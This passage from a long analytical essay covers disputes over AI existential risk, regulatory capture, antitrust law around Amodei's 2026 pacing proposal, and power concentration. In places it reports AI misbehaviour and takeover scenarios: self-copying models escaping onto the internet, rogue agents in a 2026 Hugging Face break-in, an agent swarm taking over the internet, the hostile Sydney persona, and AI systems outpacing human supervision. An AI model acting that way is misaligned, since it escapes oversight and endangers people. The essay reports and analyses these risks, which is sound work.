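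Some of the connections are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1990s email to the Extropian list in which he had said that black people were less intelligent than white people.

But an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were leading eugenicists, yet the method works. Critics can still use history to decide where to look for prejudice, such as in the assumption that a single scale can rank all minds, but they cannot use it to show whether a superintelligent machine would obey its makers.

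The paper also contains an argument that does not depend on eugenics. According to its abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a particular use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. David Parnas had said much the same about missile-defence software that lacked an exact specification. Many safety researchers would accept this point and conclude that nobody should build AGI yet.

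Ozy Brennan replied to Torres with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close links to effective altruism. Brennan conceded that the label captures assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often fail to notice. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Yet both expect AI to transform the world and think intelligence descended from humans should spread to the stars. But Brennan complained that Torres treated everyone who held one of the beliefs it covers as if they held them all. An effective altruist, for instance, may worry about AI but have no interest in living forever.

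Brennan thought the real disagreement was factual, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within 30 years would make it a priority whatever their philosophy. This is mostly right, though longtermism matters when the probability is very small. Brennan also pointed out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On policy, Yudkowsky is therefore much closer to Torres than to Andreessen, so the acronym is a poor guide to who might work with whom.

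People outside the safety camp also objected to lumping people together. James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh, who both want a left-wing futurism, compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory in an essay they discussed on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines the assumptions behind talk of AGI, warns that AGI's critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

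Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered the power of large technology companies. But they also credit Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance with moving existential risk to the centre of American policy, even though Andreessen campaigned against safety rules and Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

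### What the distraction argument has to prove

People who argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms rarely explained how. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, set the argument out in steps so that they could test it. In their version, such talk draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, letting companies turn discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

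*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds little support for most of the steps in the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives had influence long before anyone discussed extinction, and the tobacco and energy industries had usually played down the risks of their products. The paper also rejects the assumption that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another.

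In the magazine *Noema*, the computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues had given a reason to believe something like that assumption. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding where to direct it. But new attention to the risk of extinction from AI might replace attention to subjects that have nothing to do with AI. Whether it replaces attention to bias or surveillance depends on whose attention we mean, so the evidence on the public, funders and lawmakers has to be considered separately.

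### The public's attention

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

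Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In later studies, participants also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

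As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The figures in brackets are the probabilities of changes that large arising by chance, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

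| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The drop in perceived impact in May is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the larger sample in June did not reproduce it. People in the June study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments therefore give no consistent sign of distraction, though they do not prove that it never happens. The paper's title claims more than Hoes did when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

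The study may not tell us much about the effect of months of news coverage, because people read five headlines once and answered straight away. They also rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious without choosing between them, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page.

The safety camp welcomed the result. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong writer said that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which the data do not fully support. The writer was annoyed that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media, but thought this at least showed she had not favoured the safety camp.

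Another survey suggests that talk of extinction has little effect on people either way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced a lasting public movement. Their organisations want to mobilise people, so they were looking for an effective message, not testing for distraction. But if they are right, the safety camp has a practical reason to talk about the ethics camp's subjects.

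Swoboda and colleagues report a similar pattern in Google searches, where interest in AI ethics and related harms stayed steady or rose after the spring of 2023. But interest in AI in general was growing at the time, so the search data can't show whether present harms would have received even more attention without the extinction statement.

### The money

Survey experiments don't measure funding, because the public doesn't award research grants. Published grants show no sign that the ethics camp lost money early on. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

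These figures cover a few organisations over a short time, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead. The two camps also drew their private money from largely different donors. Ford was unlikely to have funded research on runaway superintelligence, and an effective altruist who thought extinction was the main danger might not have funded a study of hiring software instead.

Public money is a better place to look for a conflict. In 2023 the British government promised £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had put severe risks ahead of bias, one of the ethics camp's main subjects. But the institute's stated focus was crime and national security rather than extinction alone,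 and by then the Trump administration was hostile to work on bias, so talk of existential risk may have had little to do with the decision.

### The lawmakers' agenda

Politicians did take up warnings of existential risk. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's warning before the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note. Two months later the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

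The summit is the clearest case of one subject taking time from another. Its organisers said existing international bodies and national governments could deal with bias and misinformation better than the summit could. Swoboda and colleagues accept this defence and compare the event to a climate summit, where nobody expects a debate about local air pollution. The comparison only partly works, because companies sell the same biased software in many countries.

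Politicians still addressed present harms after the extinction statement. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the months after the statement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Take It Down Act of 2025, one of the few federal laws on harm from AI, made it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent.

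Newsom's veto is weaker evidence than it may seem, because legislators had already spent months on the bill that they might have spent on something else. Still, it is hard to find a proposal on present harms that failed because politicians were busy with the risk of extinction. Most American bills on either subject failed, and industry opposition and disagreement between the parties are at least as likely to be the reason. The opposite claim, that fear of extinction helps get present harms regulated, has not been properly tested either.

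### Distraction from the owners

Some critics used "distraction" differently, to mean that talk of rogue machines made people forget who built and owned the machines, whether or not it made them forget about bias. The reply to the pause letter contained this argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), following Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, repeated it, describing existential risk as an "ideological distraction" from companies' surveillance and their hold on computing power.

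Hoes and Gilardi's results do not test this version of the distraction claim. The immediate harms that worried their participants most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and someone can worry about all of these without asking who controls the companies. A suitable experiment would have people read about an AI that escapes control, then ask them whom they blame and what they would do about its owner.

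The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was close to such an experiment, but it had no control group. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues feared that the word "rogue" would shield OpenAI's managers from blame, but officials soon opened several investigations of the company.

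## Do safety rules concentrate power in the largest companies?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models. A company that broke the agency's safety rules could lose its licence. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet. He said the rules should not hold back start-ups or open-source projects.

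Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI companies, testified alongside him. He wanted an agency too, but he warned the senators about regulatory capture. He feared rules that did little for safety and were so burdensome that only big companies could comply. OpenAI was then the best-known AI company, and a licensing system would apply to every rival trying to catch up.

### The argument in steps

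The argument that safety rules entrench large companies goes like this:

1. Safety rules carry fixed costs. A developer must pay for lawyers, tests, audits and reports, and much of this costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million.
2. Large, established companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones.
3. The large companies help to write the rules, because they have lobbyists and know the most about the technology.
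4. Safety rules therefore protect them from competition, whatever else the rules achieve.

Fixed costs could favour large companies even if every lobbyist were sincere. If those companies also help write the rules, the advantage may be deliberate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves.

Whether a law exempts small firms matters a great deal. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year, and two firms, with revenues of $10 million and $10 billion, each earn a 10% profit before that cost.

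| | Small firm ($10 million) | Large firm ($10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the law covers everyone | 20% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| Profit or loss after paying | Loss of $1 million | Profit of $998 million |
| Cost if the law covers only revenues above $500 million | Nothing | 0.02% of revenue |

Without the $500 million threshold, the burden is a thousand times heavier for the small firm and wipes out its profit. The threshold gives the small firm a slight advantage instead. A firm that grew just past the threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue, which would probably not stop it from growing.

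The exemption may protect small firms less than the table suggests. A large firm can pass on some of its compliance costs to small firms that build products on its model. Big customers may also demand the same audits from every supplier. And if an agency can delay a new model for months, the delay may cost far more than the paperwork.

Some evidence for the argument comes from another industry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites as the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

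The argument is weaker for companies that want to build the most advanced models. For a firm that spends $1 billion on training, $2 million in compliance costs would add only 0.2% to that expense. The price of computing power keeps out far more competitors than safety reporting would.

### Who has used it

Accelerationists made the argument most forcefully. In 2022 mostly anonymous posters on Twitter, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, began calling themselves "effective accelerationists", a play on effective altruism. They thought markets and faster technological progress would solve more problems than caution could.

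The investor Marc Andreessen turned the idea into a political argument in June 2023, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story about laws against selling alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported for profit. Andreessen cast safety researchers as the Baptists and the chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. He wanted large AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could, but without government protection from start-ups or open models. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October listed existential risk among the enemies of progress, as The New York Times noted. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on Meta's board. Garry Tan, who makes a similar case on behalf of small companies that cannot absorb the costs, runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to Africanews.

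Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2023 that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting regulatory capture. He thought warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were helping people who wanted to ban open AI research, and that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Meta published its models' weights, so LeCun was defending his employer's strategy, but he had supported open research long before Meta began selling AI.

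Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an open letter with more than 70 signatories on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control could protect society. Mozilla had its own open-source AI start-up, but some signatories had no obvious commercial interest, such as the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

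Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, had no models to sell either. In June 2023 they argued that licensing would work only if nobody trained a powerful model without a licence, which would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper. Licensing would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, which made concentration a safety problem as well as a power problem. Their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology" extended the objection to any policy limiting access to AI. They preferred to strengthen defences against misuse, because access limits can fail suddenly and leave society unprepared.

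In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he was optimistic about AI but also afraid of it. Sacks blamed the company for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with revenues below $500 million from its main requirements. Sacks was also a venture investor, and the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, LeCun also accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to bring in rules that would mainly hurt open models.

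### Replies to the argument

Amodei's answer was partly sound, because a law that exempts small firms does not impose fixed costs on them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed much stricter federal rules, including mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, these would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The research-spending threshold matters because a start-up with rich investors could build a dangerous model before it had any customers. However, legislators can lower a threshold later, and Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing over time, so some may eventually fall below the proposed computing limit.

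Many large companies have also fought safety rules. At Altman's hearing, IBM's representative opposed a new agency and preferred rules on particular uses of AI. *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that no company should ask the government for more AI regulation, according to *The New York Times*. If safety rules reliably protected large companies, more of those companies would presumably want them.

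But a company can oppose one law and still shape another. It can also capture regulation by making the rules too weak to restrain it, rather than too expensive for its rivals. Anthropic faced this charge in October 2026, after a draft bill it had shown to Congress leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Most of this criticism came from people who wanted stronger rules, and a threshold exempting small firms would not have answered it.

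Markets can also become concentrated without safety rules. AI Central notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have made billions on paper from the leading AI laboratories. These ties formed because the laboratories needed money and computing power, at a time when the United States had almost no federal law on AI safety. The laboratories would still need both if every safety rule were repealed.

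### Open weights

Open weights are the hardest case because publishing them gives more people control of the model and also lets more people misuse it. Users can keep running the model if the developer raises prices, changes its rules or shuts down, and outsiders can study it closely, but nobody can cut off a criminal's access.

A size threshold does not solve this problem, because a law's burden can also depend on how a developer releases its models. Suppose a law requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. A closed company can comply by switching off access, at some cost, but an open developer can comply only by not publishing the model. In effect, the law may ban open release, which is what the closed companies' competitors do.

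Publishing models openly also spreads less power than its supporters often suggest. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2023 that a few companies still own the computing power, data and software needed to build the next model. People who rely on open models still depend on someone who can afford to keep training them. Meta released Llama 2 the same year under a licence that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask its permission to use the model. Mark Zuckerberg calls broad access the safeguard against concentrated power, but The New York Times reported that he has signalled Meta may not openly release its most powerful models in future.

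People also disagreed about how much misuse open weights add. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers measure the "marginal risk", meaning the extra harm people can do with an open model compared with closed models or an ordinary web search. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. The marginal risk changes as models improve. The benefits of publishing a model that writes slightly better spam probably outweigh the harm, but if a model could help a novice start a pandemic, one malicious user might do more damage than all the other users could make up for.

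A company that keeps such a model closed has to choose who may use it. Anthropic gave exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure. This gave defenders a head start over attackers, but it also gave the chosen companies a tool their competitors lacked. According to AI Central, an April 2026 article in *ProMarket* argued that the arrangement might break competition law.

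### Buterin's third way

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to avoid choosing between central control and open access. In *My techno-optimism*, his November 2023 response to Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology had done far more good than harm. But he thought AI might produce minds more powerful than ours, and that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He called his approach "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

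Buterin favoured technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably without giving anyone control over the people being protected. His examples included cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against epidemics, more secure software, and tools that let people check information without a central censor. These defences would make misuse of open models less dangerous, and so weaken the case for restricting access.

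He also ran nine polls on Twitter, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group. The group varied, but a majority chose delay every time. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that many people interested in technology fear a monopoly more than a delay.

The main difficulty is that most defensive software can also be used to attack. A program that finds flaws for a company to repair will find them for an intruder too. Buterin also recognised that defences might not be ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested holding developers and users liable for harm and, if that failed, cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI systems would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every machine or none, so that the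 bodies could not favour one company. But the power to shut down the world's most powerful computers would still be highly centralised, which conflicts with the plan's aim of decentralising power.

### Amodei asks rivals to slow down together

The capture argument returned in a new form on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Employees of AI companies had made a similar appeal in an open letter. Amodei argued that progress had sped up sharply that summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

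Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei did not want training to stop. He thought the pause letter of 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

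Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, and critics immediately called the plan a cartel. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguished between the plan's parts. Letting in evaluators costs Anthropic money and reduces its secrecy, so the promise is a credible sign of good faith, whereas an agreement on pace also binds Anthropic's competitors. The article questioned whether a global agreement was needed to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test, and preferred certified containment and full liability for negligence.

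Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety critic would see such an agreement as the solution to a structural risk, since any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. To an antitrust lawyer, the same agreement would look like rivals agreeing to save money and keep their positions while customers waited longer for better products.

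Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which competes with the larger laboratories, said that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". On the right, The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) repeated the argument about compliance costs, and an opinion piece in Dossier accused both the safety camp and Anthropic of wanting to become "permanent gatekeepers". China's *Global Times* saw an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

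Whether pacing helps the leading companies depends on who the limits apply to, though these critics mostly assumed it would. If the limits apply only to the most advanced models, smaller companies can keep improving and catch up, but if every company is held to the same rate of progress, the current leaders are more likely to stay ahead. Amodei's original essay left the scope of the limits to later negotiation.

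The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questioned the independence of the evaluators. It claimed that METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, was partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The article also claimed that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A company should not be able to choose and pay its own inspectors if the public is to rely on them, though these ties do not show that METR or Accenture would hide anything.

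### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts use two main tests. Under the first, they automatically condemn a "naked" agreement, whose only purpose is to restrict output, whatever reasons the companies give. Under the second, which applies when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The law firm thinks a promise to slow down together would be much harder to defend in court than joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

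A rule that restricts competition may be illegal even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable, because Congress had already chosen it.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. He called the combination "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under President Biden, agreed with Trump administration officials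 that existing law allowed companies to cooperate on safety.

They were probably right about exchanging technical warnings, which a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity had already allowed. But, as Mondaq notes, that statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, and Amodei's plan depends most on such agreements. In December 2024 the government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central.

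Congress could limit how fast companies develop AI without creating an antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American courts also generally let competitors lobby together for a law that would benefit them. Competition law can therefore stop a private pact between AI companies but offers little protection against regulatory capture.

### Lawsuits, investigations and a second essay

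Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for the companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. After Amodei's essay, lawmakers and smaller companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Amodei had described a narrow waiver, but by October the companies were seeking a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

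OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relayed a report that the three companies were also planning an industry standards body.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was by then called. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' support as acceptance. They say his request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake. The plaintiffs may struggle because Musk's statement that "Dario is right" is not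 obviously an agreement to do anything in particular.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It was looking at whether increasingly autonomous systems could harm consumers, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, and apparently not at whether the companies were acting as a cartel. The inquiry had been under way for months, so it began before Amodei's essay. A 2024 FTC study had dealt more directly with power by examining the AI laboratories' partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the new investigation also covered METR, the evaluator Amodei wanted inside the companies, and that the agency was expected to demand information within weeks.

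At the end of November, after Anthropic had gone public, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved from agreements between companies towards legislation. It proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules on the general pace of development. According to TheZvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they had complied with the rules. These last two positions addressed complaints about weak rules more than complaints about a cartel.

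Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. By Il Foglio's test this was a small sign of good faith, because Anthropic did it without a waiver or an agreement. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) disagreed, noting that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It argued that Amodei's friends, relatives and funders would end up controlling the industry through the evaluators. Mowshowitz had the opposite worry, that the companies were not giving the evaluators the full access they had promised. A public agency that chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy on the companies and guaranteed their access would partly address both concerns.

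## When did safety researchers begin to treat concentration of power as a danger in itself?

Safety researchers began to study concentration of power as a separate danger in 2024 and 2025, though some had worried about it long before. Nick Bostrom had warned that a bad singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, might last indefinitely, and OpenAI had promised in its Charter not to concentrate power unduly. But those who raised the problem usually listed it among several and worked mostly on the others.

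In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe included "robust totalitarianism" among the extreme risks of AI. He thought that lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons might shift power from the public to its leaders, even in democracies. He gave this a few sentences in a long document that also covered arms races, job losses and technical safety.

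By 2025 language models could do a good deal of office work, which made it easier to imagine a government or company replacing most of its staff with them. Some researchers came to the subject from work on AI itself. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with a researcher at the Forethought institute, says he had studied how fast AI might improve and "more recently" turned to coups. The two subjects are connected because the faster AI improves, the further its owner can get ahead of everyone else.

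### Slow routes to catastrophe

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned the distinction behind that remark. She observed that people usually thought of existential risk from AI as decisive, caused by one sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She proposed that the risk could also be accumulative, with smaller disruptions weakening society until a shock it could once have survived caused a permanent collapse.

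Her illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants spread personalised propaganda, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design deadly germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for workers to retrain. These problems worsen one another. For instance, when governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

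Many of these were the ethics camp's subjects, and Kasirzadeh thought her hypothesis could reconcile the two sides. It gives safety researchers a reason to care about surveillance before anyone builds a superintelligence. Ethics researchers need it less, since they already oppose surveillance whether or not it leads to a collapse. The last step, the collapse itself, is the hardest to defend, because societies have recovered from wars, famines and depressions. Accumulative risk also doesn't require concentrated power, since governments and AI companies might be weaker after a collapse too.

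### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues began by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. The colleagues included David Krueger, who had wanted to drop the division between accident and misuse. The group thought that people steer these institutions partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but that it matters more that the institutions need people in order to function. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

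In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A customer can buy a coffee because thousands of people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and make it, and has the money because somebody needs the customer's work too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. If AI can do both more cheaply, money stops flowing to workers, and firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't.

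Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but most of the economy no longer serves their purposes. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

Their argument about culture is similar. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it would eventually die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideas could become. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to one another would not have that limit. They give a small early example in Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users published their conversations with Sydney, developers trained later models on that text, and other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

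States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police whom a ruler mistreats may let somebody else take over, and individual officers can refuse an order. Governments that could automate these jobs would have less reason to fear disloyalty or refusal. AI might also help them predict protests and stop them before they began.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one. If the state supported people who lost their wages, for example, this would only shift the burden. The state would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes as it once did, while they would depend on its payments and have less power to object if it treated them badly.

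This can happen without anyone planning it and without any AI system disobeying its instructions, so research on making each system obedient is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many decisions AI makes, taxing its revenue, limiting its role in some areas and inventing faster democratic procedures. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a type of risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event.

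Petr Jedlička objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would notice and fight back. He complained that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh both described feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form movements, pass laws and reverse trends, he argued, and the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval before the AI exists. He borrowed an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

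The investigations and calls for a slowdown in 2026 give this objection some support. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that whoever moves first gains an advantage, so the others feel they have to follow. They accept that countries could prevent this by acting together, and they call for such cooperation. The disagreement is about how likely that cooperation is, and neither paper can settle that.

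A power critic might object to the word "humanity". If AI systems do all the work, somebody presumably owns them, and most people would lose power to a few owners. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possible but think the owners could lose control too, because the systems would work too fast for anyone to supervise. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocracy lost power to other people.

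### Wages and oil

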